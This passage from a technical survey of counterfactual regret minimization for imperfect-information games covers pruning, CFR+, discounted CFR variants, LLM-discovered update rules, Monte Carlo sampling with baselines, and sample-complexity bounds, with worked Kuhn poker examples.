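Skipping the branch is harmless during this time because the player never takes the action, so nothing that happens after it affects the opponent's regrets or the player's own regrets elsewhere in the tree. When the pause ends, the program computes a best response, within the skipped branch, to the opponent's average strategy over the skipped iterations. It then updates the regrets as if the player had used that response in each skipped iteration. This produces no positive regret over the interval at the information sets in the branch, so CFR's bound still holds, and one pass over the branch replaces $m$ passes.

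In Kuhn poker, player 1 should never open with a bet when holding the Queen. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, betting loses 1/2 on average and passing loses 1/3. Player 1 is dealt the Queen one time in three, so near equilibrium the cumulative regret for betting falls by about 1/18 per iteration. The largest payoff after the bet is 2 and the smallest reachable payoff is −2, so the regret can rise by at most 4 per iteration. If it has reached −400 after 7,200 iterations, the program can skip the bet for the next 100 iterations.

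The rule is cautious, because it assumes that chance and the opponent always steer play towards $I$. Brown and Sandholm therefore also give a test that the program can apply as it goes along. If the pause began after iteration $T_0$, it can continue through iteration $T_1$ as long as

$$R^{T_0}(I,a) + \sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T_1} \Big(U(I,a)\,\pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I) - v_i(\sigma^t,I)\Big) \le 0.$$

The left side uses the action's best possible payoff in every skipped iteration, weighted by the actual reach probability. For the Queen, this weight is 1/3, so the regret can rise by at most 4/3 per iteration and the pause lasts at least 300 iterations instead of 100.

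Extreme payoffs shorten an action's pauses only if they can be reached after that action. If one leaf after the action had a payoff of 100 instead of 1, a regret of −1,000 would justify a pause of only about ten iterations, however unlikely that leaf was. In exploratory runs, Brown and Sandholm found that replacing $U(I,a)$ with a more accurate estimate of the attainable payoff improved performance, but their main experiments kept the safe value $U(I,a)$. If the estimate is too low, a pause can last too long, which slows CFR's convergence but does not prevent it.

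Partial pruning, an older technique, skips a player's updates at positions the opponent's current strategy never reaches. Regret-based pruning also skips positions the player's own strategy avoids. If each player avoids 90 per cent of the positions, partial pruning visits a tenth of the tree and regret-based pruning visits about a hundredth. In Brown and Sandholm's experiments, regret-based pruning was more than ten times as fast as partial pruning, and its advantage grew with the size of the game.

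When a pause ends, their 2016 method, Total RBP, sets the regrets in the branch as if the player had used a best response to the opponent's average strategy in every iteration since the start. The program can therefore free the memory holding the old regrets when a pause begins. Brown and Sandholm prove that the algorithm needs to visit certain poor actions only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ iterations. The number of visits is logarithmic because both the accumulated disadvantage of such an action and the length of the pause grow in proportion to $T$.

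For the Queen's bet in Kuhn poker, the pause after iteration $T$ lasts about $T/72$ iterations, so the iteration count grows by a factor of about 73/72 between visits. The program therefore visits the action about 500 times between iterations 1,000 and 1,000,000. If the difference $U(I,a) - L(I)$ were ten times as large and the disadvantage the same, it would make about 5,000 visits. The number of visits here grows only linearly with the range. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) renames the method best-response pruning and reports that it cut memory use by a factor of seven.

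## Costly mistakes and the weight given to early rounds

A single bad round can slow regret matching for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Brown and Sandholm show this with a one-player example in their 2019 paper on discounting. An agent chooses repeatedly between three actions with payoffs 0, 1 and −1,000,000. It starts with equal probabilities, so the first round earns −333,333 on average and leaves regrets of 333,333, 333,334 and −666,667. The third regret is negative and keeps falling, so the agent never takes that action again. But the other two regrets are almost equal, so the agent keeps choosing between those actions nearly at random. It settles on the second action, the best one, only in round 471,407.

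### Where the 471,407 rounds come from

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the first and second actions in a later round, with $p + q = 1$. The agent earns $q$, so the first total changes by $-q$ and the second by $1 - q = p$. The gap between the totals therefore widens by 1 per round, so it is $t$ after $t$ rounds.

The step $(-q, p)$ is at right angles to the vector of the two totals, because regret matching makes the totals proportional to $(p, q)$. This is the orthogonality that proved the regret bound. The squared length of the vector grows by $p^2 + q^2$, which is at most 1 per round, and it starts at about $2.2 \times 10^{11}$. So the vector turns while its length stays almost constant at

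$$333{,}333 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 471{,}404.$$

The agent drops the first action when its total reaches zero. At that point, the second total and the gap both equal the length. The gap grows by 1 per round, so this takes about 471,404 rounds. The other three rounds come from the slight growth in length and from counting in whole rounds.

Linear weighting gives round $t$ the weight $t$ when adding up regrets. The gap after $t$ rounds becomes $1 + 2 + \dots + t = t(t+1)/2$, while the length still grows by less than a tenth of one per cent. Setting $t(t+1)/2$ equal to 471,404 gives $t \approx 970$, the figure that Brown and Sandholm report. The number of rounds now grows with the square root of the size of the bad payoff. If that payoff were −100,000,000, equal weights would need 47 million rounds and linear weights about 9,700.

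The first round also makes the average strategy worse, and the average is what CFR returns. With equal weights, the average after 10,000 rounds still plays the third action with probability 1/30,000, which loses 33 per round. Weighting round $t$ by $t$ in the average reduces that loss to 0.007. But weighting only the average leaves the regrets unchanged, so after 10,000 rounds the agent still splits its play almost evenly between the actions with payoffs 0 and 1, and loses about half a unit per round.

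### RM+ and CFR+

The variant of CFR called CFR+ came from Oskari Tammelin, whom Schmid describes as a hobbyist. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, reported that the new algorithm typically needed at least ten times less computing time than earlier ones. It replaces regret matching with RM+, which resets negative totals to zero after every round:

$$Q^t(a) = \max\big(0,\; Q^{t-1}(a) + r^t(a)\big), \qquad x^{t+1}(a) \propto Q^t(a).$$

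CFR+ also updates the two players in turn instead of together, and weights round $t$ by $t$ in the average strategy.

Truncation helps when the best action changes. Suppose action A pays 1 and action B pays 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. Under regret matching, B's total regret is −999.5 at the swap, and the agent needs another 1,000 rounds to bring it above zero, losing 1 in each. Under RM+, B's total is zero at the swap. The agent plays B with probability 2/3 in the second round after the swap and with certainty from the third, so it loses 4/3 in total. In the Kuhn poker run described earlier, player 2 kept calling with the Queen through iteration 9. Against the same play by player 1, RM+ would have started folding sometimes in iteration 5.

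Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) proved a formal version of this in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*. They showed that the regret of RM+ against strategies that may switch action up to $k-1$ times is at most $k\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$. With regret matching, this regret can be proportional to $T$ even when $k = 2$, as in the example.

RM+ does not help with the million-unit payoff, because there the problem is two large positive totals. Both rules need the same 471,407 rounds.

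The ordinary regret bound carries over from regret matching. Truncation only ever raises a total, so $Q^T(a) \ge R^T(a)$, and the argument about squared lengths gives $Q^T(a) \le \Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$ as before. For linear averaging one needs a bound on the regret with weights $t$. Since $r^t(a) \le Q^t(a) - Q^{t-1}(a)$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T t\,r^t(a) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T t\big(Q^t(a) - Q^{t-1}(a)\big) = T\,Q^T(a) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} Q^t(a) \;\le\; T\,Q^T(a).$$

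The last step holds because no $Q^t(a)$ is negative. Dividing by the total weight $T(T+1)/2$ gives a weighted average regret of at most $2\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt{T}$, twice the bound for plain CFR.

The same step fails for regret matching because its totals can be far below zero. In the swapping example, B's total is back near zero after 2,000 rounds, so the ordinary regret is small. If round $t$ has weight $t$, the second half counts three times as much as the first, and the weighted average regret is about 1/2. Tammelin and colleagues found that linear averaging also made plain CFR worse in practice.

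Their tests compare the two algorithms on matrix games. The first game is a version of matching pennies in which the row player wins 1 if both coins show heads, wins 4 if both show tails, and otherwise loses 2. The others are ten random games with 1,000 actions per player.

| Game | Target exploitability | Iterations, CFR | Iterations, CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | $10^{-3}$ | 3,539 | 343 |
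| Random games | $10^{-3}$ | 510 | 83 |
| Random games | $10^{-4}$ | more than 10,000 | 331 |
| Random games | $10^{-6}$ | not reached | 4,836 |

CFR+ is not always this fast. Brown and Sandholm give a game with two actions per player and payoffs 1, 0.9, −0.7 and 1 in which the error of CFR+ shrinks more slowly than $1/T$.

### The solution of limit hold'em

CFR+ made it possible to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em without merging any hands that differ strategically. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced the result in January 2015 in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* and published an extended account under the same title in 2017.

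Removing symmetries between suits leaves $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets, about a thousand times as many as in any imperfect-information game solved before. The regrets and average strategy would have filled 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. The program stored them as compressed whole numbers on the disks of 200 machines and decompressed each part of the game only when updating it. It ran for 1,579 iterations of about an hour each, taking 68.5 days and using 900 years of processor time.

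The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved when a lifetime of play could not distinguish the strategy from an exact solution. They take a lifetime to be 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years against a perfect opponent, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so over that many hands luck could hide an average loss of about one thousandth of a big blind per hand at 95 per cent confidence.

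The regret bounds give almost no information about this computation. Even the version that counts betting sequences instead of information sets allows an average regret of about 6,700 big blinds after 1,579 iterations, before the doubling for linear averaging. No player can lose more than 24 big blinds in a hand. The bounds do not cover the published strategy, which came from the last iteration. The program also computed an average strategy, but it was more exploitable.

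The solution gave researchers a new way to measure older programs, by playing them against it. The University of Alberta's 2007 competition entry was exploitable for 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but lost only 27 thousandths per hand to the new strategy. A near-equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so matches against it reveal only some of them.

### Linear and discounted CFR

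Linear CFR, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, weights round $t$ by $t$ in both the regrets and the average. This avoids the failure in the swapping example, because the local learners now minimise regret under the same weights that are used in the average strategy. Multiplying the stored totals by $t/(t+1)$ after round $t$ has the same effect.

Discounted CFR generalises this with three parameters. After round $t$ the program multiplies

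- positive regret totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$,
- negative regret totals by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$,
- the running sum for the average strategy by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$.

Linear CFR is the case (1, 1, 1). CFR+ with weights $t^2$ in the average corresponds to $(\infty, -\infty, 2)$, and Brown and Sandholm found it faster than CFR+ with weights $t$. They recommend (3/2, 0, 2), and "discounted CFR" usually refers to this setting when no parameters are given.

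With β = 0, every negative total halves each round, so it never falls below −2Δ. An action that becomes good can therefore return quickly, but pruning cannot pause an action for long, because long pauses require very negative totals. Setting β = 1/2 lets totals fall to about $-\Delta\sqrt{T}$, which makes long pauses possible again.

The setting α = 3/2 discounts early mistakes much less than linear CFR does. The factors $t^{3/2}/(t^{3/2}+1)$ approach 1 so quickly that the first round always keeps at least about a ninth of its weight. In the million-unit example, the argument about the turning vector then gives about 52,000 rounds, which is nine times faster than CFR+ but more than fifty times slower than linear CFR. The time again grows in proportion to the size of the bad payoff, because it grows with the square root only when the discount tends to zero.

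### Worse bounds, faster programs

All these variants have worst-case bounds of the same form as plain CFR's, with Δ as a factor and $\sqrt{T}$ in the denominator, but with different constants. The table gives each constant relative to plain CFR's, ignoring terms that vanish for large $T$, and the resulting number of iterations needed to reach a given duality gap.

| Algorithm | Constant | Iterations required by the bound |
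|---|---|---|
| CFR | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CFR | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| CFR+, average weighted by $t$ | 2 | 4 |
| CFR+, average weighted by $t^2$ | 3 | 9 |
| Discounted CFR (3/2, 0, 2) | 6 | 36 |
| Discounted CFR (3/2, 1/2, 2) | 9 | 81 |

No choice of weights can improve on plain CFR in this kind of bound. If round $t$ has weight $w_t$, the bound on the weighted average regret for regret matching is

$$\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\;\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}}{\sum_t w_t},$$

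and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the fraction is smallest when all weights are equal. Against arbitrary payoffs a late round is no more informative than an early one, so ignoring some of the rounds only loses information.

In self-play the late rounds are more informative, because the early opponents were playing almost at random. Equal weights also limit how fast the average strategy can improve. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker played at random in the first round, where the duality gap is 11/12, and then played an exact equilibrium for 999 rounds. The equal-weight average could still have a gap of up to 0.0009, while with weights $t^2$ the gap could be at most about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Weighting late rounds heavily helps to the extent that the strategies improve. If they keep cycling, heavy weighting in effect averages over fewer rounds, so less of the cycle cancels.

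Brown and Sandholm tested the variants on a five-card version of Goofspiel and on four no-limit hold'em subgames, run for 32,768 iterations each, that were produced by Libratus, the program that beat top professionals. Subgames 1 and 3 start with 500 dollars in the pot, so a player can bet about 40 times the pot, and a bad all-in bet is a very costly mistake. Subgames 2 and 4 start with 4,780 and 3,750 dollars in the pot, so a player can bet only four or five times the pot.

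Linear CFR was far ahead of CFR+ in subgames 1 and 3 over practical run lengths, which Brown and Sandholm put at 100 to 1,000 iterations. It did poorly in Goofspiel, which probably has no very costly mistakes, and fell behind CFR+ over very long runs. Discounted CFR matched CFR+ in Goofspiel and did at least as well in every other game, usually beating it by a factor of two or three. The players can win or lose 20,000 dollars in all four subgames, so Δ is the same in each and cannot explain the differences between them. Those differences depended on how large the worst mistakes were compared with the money normally at stake.

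Combining linear weights on the regrets with truncation at zero did worse than either linear CFR or CFR+, although it has the same bound as linear CFR. Replacing regret matching with NormalHedge, a parameter-free relative of Hedge, improved discounted CFR in subgames 1 and 3, but each iteration took five times as long.

### Changing the discounts during the run

With γ = 2, the factor $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$ passes 0.9 after only 19 iterations. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, argue that this leaves too much weight on early strategies. An earlier method, Dynamic DCFR, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that adjusts the three parameters as the program runs, at a cost of 24 hours on 200 processor cores. Zhang and colleagues replace the agent with fixed formulas for iteration $t$ of a run of $n$:

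$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{3t}{n}, \qquad \beta = -1 - \frac{2t}{n}, \qquad \gamma = 30 - \frac{5t}{n}.$$

The important change is the large γ. At the end of the run, the iteration halfway through has about a hundred-millionth of the weight of the last one, compared with a quarter under γ = 2. A second version starts γ at 15. The paper also applies the γ formula to PCFR+, a variant of CFR+ that uses the last payoffs as a prediction of the next ones.

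The tests covered 17 games at 1,000 iterations each, with discounted CFR, Dynamic DCFR, PCFR+ and a dynamically discounted PCFR+ as baselines. On the ten games in the main comparison, PCFR+ with the schedule starting at 30 reached an exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude below the best baseline on average. That average depends heavily on games where the error was already tiny and kept shrinking exponentially. Scheduled PCFR+ roughly matched the baselines in the 24-card version of Leduc poker and in six-sided Liar's Dice, and did slightly worse in the smaller Battleship game. Discounted CFR with the schedule beat scheduled PCFR+ in Leduc poker, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for large poker games. They accept that the advantage may shrink as games grow.

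They also checked whether throwing away the first third of the iterations would be enough. This matched discounted CFR by the end of the run but did worse than the schedules. Keeping γ fixed at 30 did worse than letting it fall.

The theorem for scheduled discounted CFR contains the factor $(\gamma_{\max}+1) \times 8/3$, which is about 83 when γ starts at 30. Its bound therefore requires about 6,800 times as many iterations as the bound for plain CFR, although the algorithm was much faster in practice. The theorem also assumes simultaneous updates, while the experiments updated the players in turn.

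Discounting can also be used in games too large for a table of regrets. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to approximate the totals, and apply discounting and truncation to the networks' targets. They report faster convergence than other neural methods that work without a model of the game, and stronger play in a large poker game.

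### Update rules written by a language model

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) automated the design of these rules. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) proposes changes to a program and a scoring function determines which versions to keep and develop further. The search began from CFR+ and could rewrite the code for accumulating regrets, turning them into a strategy, and adding strategies to the average. The score was the exploitability reached on four small games.

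The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, adjusts its discounts to the size of recent regrets, boosts positive regrets by 10 per cent, uses the latest regrets as a prediction, and leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. Li and colleagues compared it with seven baselines over 1,000 iterations on 18 games, including the four from the search. The baselines were CFR, CFR+, linear CFR, discounted CFR, PCFR+, a discounted PCFR+ and the scheduled PCFR+ with γ starting at 30. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 games and was in the top three on all 18.

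Li and colleagues then removed the components one at a time. On the 14 games outside the search, removing the 500-iteration delay typically made exploitability about 100 times higher. Removing the separate treatment of negative regrets made it about 12 times higher, and removing prediction made it 8 times higher. The boost and the adjustment to recent regrets made little difference on these games but mattered on the four games used in the search, which is a sign of overfitting. WOP-CFR, a simplified algorithm with only the three important components, was about 1.3 times better than VAD-CFR on the 14 new games and about 6 times worse on the four search games.

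Two of these findings are less novel than they look. Li and colleagues call their discount on negative regrets (β = −0.1) extreme, but the factor multiplying those regrets only falls from 1/2 to 1/3 over 1,000 iterations, while discounted CFR uses 1/2 throughout. Their test replaced β = −0.1 with β = 1.5, so it shows that negative regrets need a stronger discount than positive ones. Brown and Sandholm's setting already provided this. The 500-iteration delay is half the length of every run, and the tests do not show whether it would suit runs of 200 or 20,000 iterations.

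The work comes from a single run of the search, has no convergence proof, and covers games with at most about 350,000 information sets. None of the 18 games has stakes as lopsided as those in the no-limit subgames with small pots.

VAD-CFR also depends on the unit in which payoffs are measured. Its code assumes that the regret in one round is at most about 2, and it never lets a regret total fall below −20. These numbers are reasonable for small games with payoffs of a few units. Multiplying the payoffs by 100, as when dollars are counted in cents, would make the −20 limit a hundred times tighter relative to the stakes and change how the algorithm plays. WOP-CFR has no such constants, so the simplification also restored the scale invariance of regret matching.

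## Sampling the game and the wider range of estimated payoffs

The algorithms described so far walk through the whole game tree in every round, which is impossible in the largest games. At the speed of the 2007 poker program, one pass over limit Texas hold'em would take a single processor core about 2,100 years. The program that solved the game in 2015 spent more than half a processor-year on each pass. *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (Davis, Schmid and Bowling, 2019) notes that many popular poker games have more states than the universe has atoms.

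Programs for such games sample the tree instead. Libratus and a later poker program, Pluribus, relied on a precomputed strategy for the whole game. Farina and colleagues report that both teams computed these strategies with variants of Monte Carlo CFR because the tree was too large for even a moderate number of full passes.

### Unbiased estimates from part of the tree

Lanctot and colleagues introduced Monte Carlo CFR in 2009. In each round the program picks a random set $Q$ of leaves and ignores the rest. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that $Q$ contains the leaf $z$. The program then estimates the counterfactual value of an information set $I$ by

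$$\tilde v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{z \in Q \text{ below } I} \frac{1}{q(z)}\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,\pi^\sigma(h,z)\,u_i(z),$$

where $h$ is the position in $I$ on the way to $z$. Apart from the division by $q(z)$ and the missing leaves, this is the formula for the exact value. A leaf appears in the sum with probability $q(z)$ and then counts $1/q(z)$ times, so on average it contributes exactly what it should. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and so are the regrets that the program computes from it.

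Full CFR is the special case in which $Q$ always contains every leaf. The 2007 poker program is another, in which $Q$ contains all leaves that follow one deal of the cards. In that case, $q(z)$ is the probability of the deal, which is also a factor of $\pi_{-i}^\sigma$, so the two cancel.

The average strategy is harder to compute with sampling, because the program visits most information sets only occasionally. Lanctot and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the program adds the current strategy to a running sum at each visit, weighted by the number of rounds since the last visit. This doesn't give the correct average, but it worked well in their tests. Dividing each contribution by the probability of the visit would make the sum unbiased.

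### Outcome sampling

Outcome sampling visits one leaf per round:

1. The program walks from the root to a leaf $z$. At each position it picks one action from a sampling strategy that gives every action a positive probability.
2. On the way down it multiplies up the reach probabilities of chance and the players, and separately the sampling probabilities, whose product is $q(z)$.
3. On the way back up, at each information set on the path, it gives the sampled action $a$ the estimated value $W = u_i(z)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,\pi^\sigma(ha,z)/q(z)$, where $ha$ is the position after $a$. All other actions get the value zero.
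4. It adds $W(1-\sigma_i(I)(a))$ to the regret of $a$ and $-W\sigma_i(I)(a)$ to the regret of every other action.

Suppose both players in Kuhn poker choose uniformly at random and the program samples in the same way. Player 1 gets the King and player 2 the Queen. Player 1 passes, player 2 bets, and player 1 calls and wins 2. This path has probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/48. The deal and player 2's bet together have probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so the estimated value of calling is 2 × (1/12) ÷ (1/48) = 8. The estimated value of folding is zero. Player 1 calls half the time, so the estimated value of the information set is 4, and the update adds +4 to the regret for calling and −4 to the regret for folding.

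The probabilities of the deal and of player 2's bet cancel in this calculation, leaving only a division by 1/4. This is the probability that the program sampled player 1's two choices, the pass and the call. Payoffs between −2 and 2 therefore enter the update as numbers between −8 and 8, so the effective payoff range is four times Δ.

The table shows what can happen in one round to the regret for calling with the King after a pass and a bet.

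| Sampled play | Probability | Regret added for calling |
|---|---|---|
| King, pass, bet, call | 1/24 | +4 |
| King, pass, bet, fold | 1/24 | +2 |
| Anything else | 22/24 | 0 |

The mean is 1/4, the regret that full CFR adds in this round. The standard deviation is 0.88, or 3.5 times the mean.

The multiplier grows with the number of choices a player makes. In the earlier example of ten successive two-way choices, uniform sampling reaches each final action with probability 1/1,024, so a payoff of 1 would count as 1,024 in the last update.

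### External sampling

External sampling avoids this multiplier by sampling only the moves that the player being updated does not control. The program updates one player at a time and tries every action at that player's positions. Where chance or the opponent moves, it draws one action with its actual probability and repeats that choice at any other position in the same information set.

The probability of including a leaf is then $q(z) = \pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$, which cancels the same product in the numerator of the estimate. The estimated value of an action is therefore the player's expected payoff against the sampled moves. This is an average of actual payoffs, so it stays within their range.

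In the Kuhn example, suppose the program deals player 1 the King and samples a bet as player 2's response to a pass. It then evaluates both of player 1's replies, which pay +2 for calling and −1 for folding. Choosing between them uniformly earns 1/2 on average, so the regret for calling is +1.5. This happens in one round out of six on average, so the mean is again 1/4, but the standard deviation falls to 0.56.

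### The regret bound and the cost of an iteration

Let δ be the smallest probability with which the program samples any leaf that chance and the opponent can reach. Lanctot and colleagues prove a bound for outcome sampling that holds with probability at least $1-p$:

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \left(M_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,N_i}{p}}\right) \frac{\Delta_i\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\delta\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $M_i$ is the constant from the sharper bound for full CFR, and $N_i$ is the number of groups of information sets in the definition of $M_i$. The first term in the bracket bounds the local learners' regret on the estimated values. The second bounds the difference between estimated and true regret. The errors of different rounds have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their sum typically grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

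The published theorem shortens the bracket to $(1+\sqrt{2/p})\,M_i$. This step needs $M_i \ge \sqrt{|\mathcal{I}_i| N_i}$, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $M_i \le \sqrt{|\mathcal{I}_i| N_i}$. The short form therefore follows only if all groups have the same size, as they do in Kuhn poker.

The bound includes the factor 1/δ because an estimate can be up to 1/δ times as large as a real payoff. For external sampling, the same bound holds with δ = 1, since its estimates stay within the payoff range. External sampling therefore needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR. With $p = 0.05$ and equal groups, its average regret bound is 7.3 times that of full CFR, so it needs about 54 times as many iterations to guarantee the same average regret.

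Each iteration is far cheaper, however. Lanctot and colleagues measured the average time per iteration in four games.

| Game | Positions (millions) | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker with 500 cards | 22.4 | 28 s | 0.099 ms | 0.046 ms |
| Goofspiel | 98.3 | 110 s | 150 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 70.4 | 38 s | 70 ms | 0.062 ms |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 | 120 s | 28 ms | 0.085 ms |

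In the 500-card game, an iteration with external sampling is about 280,000 times as fast as a full pass. Even with 54 times as many iterations, the program reaches the same guarantee in about one five-thousandth of the time. In games where both players make about the same number of decisions, the time per iteration grows only with the square root of the number of positions.

The bound for outcome sampling is too pessimistic to justify the method. With uniform sampling in the 500-card game, δ is about one in two million, so the bound requires about $4 \times 10^{12}$ times as many iterations as the bound for external sampling. Much of this gap arises because the proof bounds the numerator of the estimate by 1. If the program samples chance and the opponent with their actual probabilities, those probabilities cancel and no payoff grows more than fourfold, so the proof works with 1/4 in place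 of δ.

The number of iterations needed typically grows by less than the square of the multiplier. An estimate that multiplies a payoff by $1/q$ but occurs with probability $q$ has a mean square $1/q$ times the squared payoff. Regret matching's bound depends on the sum of the squared ranges, so on average the number of iterations grows in proportion to $1/q$.

In the experiments, sampling usually beat full CFR by a wide margin. Both sampling methods visited a few million positions to bring the duality gap below 0.5 in Goofspiel, while full CFR visited 2.5 billion. External sampling also clearly beat full CFR in the 500-card game and in Princess and Monster, but outcome sampling did worse than full CFR in latent tic-tac-toe. In that game, full CFR visits 142 million positions on its first pass, but with partial pruning it visits as few as 5 million on later passes. Outcome sampling worked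 well in all four games when it picked a uniformly random action 60 per cent of the time and otherwise followed the current strategy. Lanctot and colleagues found this interesting because the bound favours making δ as large as possible.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine sampling with solving a restricted game in *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*. The restricted game saves work by containing only some of the actions, and their algorithms add best responses to it as they go. Sampling this game instead of making full passes over it reduces the computing time in their bound from the cube of the restricted game's size to the square.

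### Baselines

Adding 100 to every payoff of player 1 in Kuhn poker affects outcome sampling but not full CFR or external sampling. Outcome sampling compares the payoff of the action it tried with the zero it gives to the actions it didn't try. With the King, a sampled call now adds +204 to the regret for calling, and a sampled fold adds −198. The mean is still 1/4, but the standard deviation rises from 0.88 to 58.

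One step in the proof of the outcome sampling bound requires zero to lie within the payoff range. The shifted game doesn't meet this condition, so its bound must use the largest absolute payoff, 102, instead of Δ = 4.

A baseline removes most of this noise. It is a guess $b(h,a)$ at the value of action $a$ at position $h$. The program uses the guess for actions it did not sample, and corrects the guess for the action it did sample:

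$$\hat u(h,a) = b(h,a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[a \text{ sampled}]}{\xi(h,a)}\,\big(\hat u(ha) - b(h,a)\big).$$

Here $\xi(h,a)$ is the probability of sampling $a$ at $h$, and $\hat u(ha)$ is the estimate from further down the tree, which already includes the corrections there. The corrected estimate is unbiased for any baseline $b$, because the indicator divided by $\xi$ has mean 1, so $b$ cancels on average. Statisticians call this a control variate. A baseline of zero gives ordinary outcome sampling.

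If the baseline for the King in the shifted game is exactly 102 for calling and 99 for folding, both estimates are right whichever action the program samples, so every visit to the information set adds 3 to the regret for calling. One round in twelve visits the set, so the mean per round is again 1/4. The standard deviation is 0.83, all of it from whether the round visits the set.

Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018) introduced baselines to CFR in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. They cite a theorem of Gibson and colleagues whose regret bound has separate terms for the range and the variance of the estimates, so a smaller variance improves the guarantee. Their baseline is a running average of past estimates for each action at each information set, with half the weight on each new estimate.

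They tested it on Leduc poker, a game with six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. The variance of the estimates fell by three orders of magnitude. With the update rule of CFR+, the method needed about one million iterations to reach the same precision as plain Monte Carlo CFR, which needed hundreds of millions, 250 times as many. The gain was small unless the baseline depended on the action and the corrected estimates were also used in the estimates further up the tree.

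CFR+ had not worked well with sampling. In Schmid and colleagues' test without baselines, it fell behind ordinary Monte Carlo CFR after about ten million iterations. A likely reason is that resetting negative regret totals to zero discards some downward errors but keeps the upward ones, so noise pushes the totals up.

Davis and colleagues improved the baseline by storing a value for each position instead of each information set. In poker, the value of an action depends heavily on the opponent's cards, and a baseline for the whole information set averages over them. The program can use the hidden cards during training because it plays both sides. In tests on Leduc poker, this reduced the variance by more than another order of magnitude. It also takes more memory, because the number of stored values grows with the number of positions, not just the number of information sets.

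To compute their predictive baseline, the program updates the regrets on the sampled path, computes the strategy for the next round, and uses the same path to estimate that strategy's value. This estimate becomes the next baseline. They combine this with a scheme that samples only the public actions and considers all private hands together. Once the program has sampled every outcome at least once, the baseline equals the true value of the current strategy, and the estimated values have zero variance. The only randomness left is in which information sets each round updates.

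Davis and colleagues also ran a test much like the shifted Kuhn game, using a version of Leduc poker in which player 2 pays player 1 an extra 100 chips after every hand. Every learned baseline they tried did far better than using no baseline.

### Learning only from one's own games

Outcome sampling can also work for a player who doesn't know the rules or the opponent's strategy. If the opponent's moves come from actual play, their probabilities cancel in the estimate, so the player needs to know only the probabilities of their own moves. The player sees only their own information sets, actions and payoffs. Learning speed is then measured by the number of games played.

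Suppose each game lasts $H$ steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, so the payoff range can be as large as $H$. Let $S$ be the total number of information set–action pairs across both players. Bai and colleagues prove that some games require on the order of $S/\varepsilon^2$ plays to reach a duality gap of $\varepsilon$, and give a mirror descent algorithm that needs about $H^3 S/\varepsilon^2$.

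*Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) raises the lower bound to the order of $HS/\varepsilon^2$ for games in which the number of actions varies between information sets, and matches it up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor $H$ comes from the payoff range. In the paper's hard example, the player picks one of $K$ actions at the start and then receives the same reward $H$ times without any further choice. Telling the $K$ actions apart takes on the order of $K(H/\varepsilon)^2$ games, which equals $HS/\varepsilon^2$ because the number of information set–action pairs, $S$, is about $KH$.

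The algorithms that come close to these bounds rely on balanced exploration. A player who chooses uniformly at each information set visits the sets in small branches much more often than those in large ones. Suppose one opening action leads to a single final decision, while the other leads to a choice among nine options, each followed by its own final decision. Uniform play reaches the first final decision half the time and each of the other nine only one time in 18, so the largest multiplier for reaching a final decision is 18. A balanced player picks actions in proportion to the number of final decisions that follow them. They choose the first opening action one time in ten and reach every final decision with probability 1/10, which lowers the largest multiplier to 10.

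Bai and colleagues use such a policy for each depth of the tree. They also add a small multiple of its reach probability to the denominator of each estimate. This makes the estimated losses slightly too low but limits how large they can get, so the bound can hold with high probability.

Fiegel and colleagues use the follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) algorithm, which is closely related to mirror descent. The table gives the number of games divided by $S/\varepsilon^2$, omitting logarithmic factors.

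| Algorithm | Games | Must know the player's tree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced CFR (Bai and colleagues) | $H^4$ | yes |
| Balanced mirror descent (Bai and colleagues) | $H^3$ | yes |
| Adaptive FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | $H^2$ | no |
| Balanced FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | $H$ | yes |

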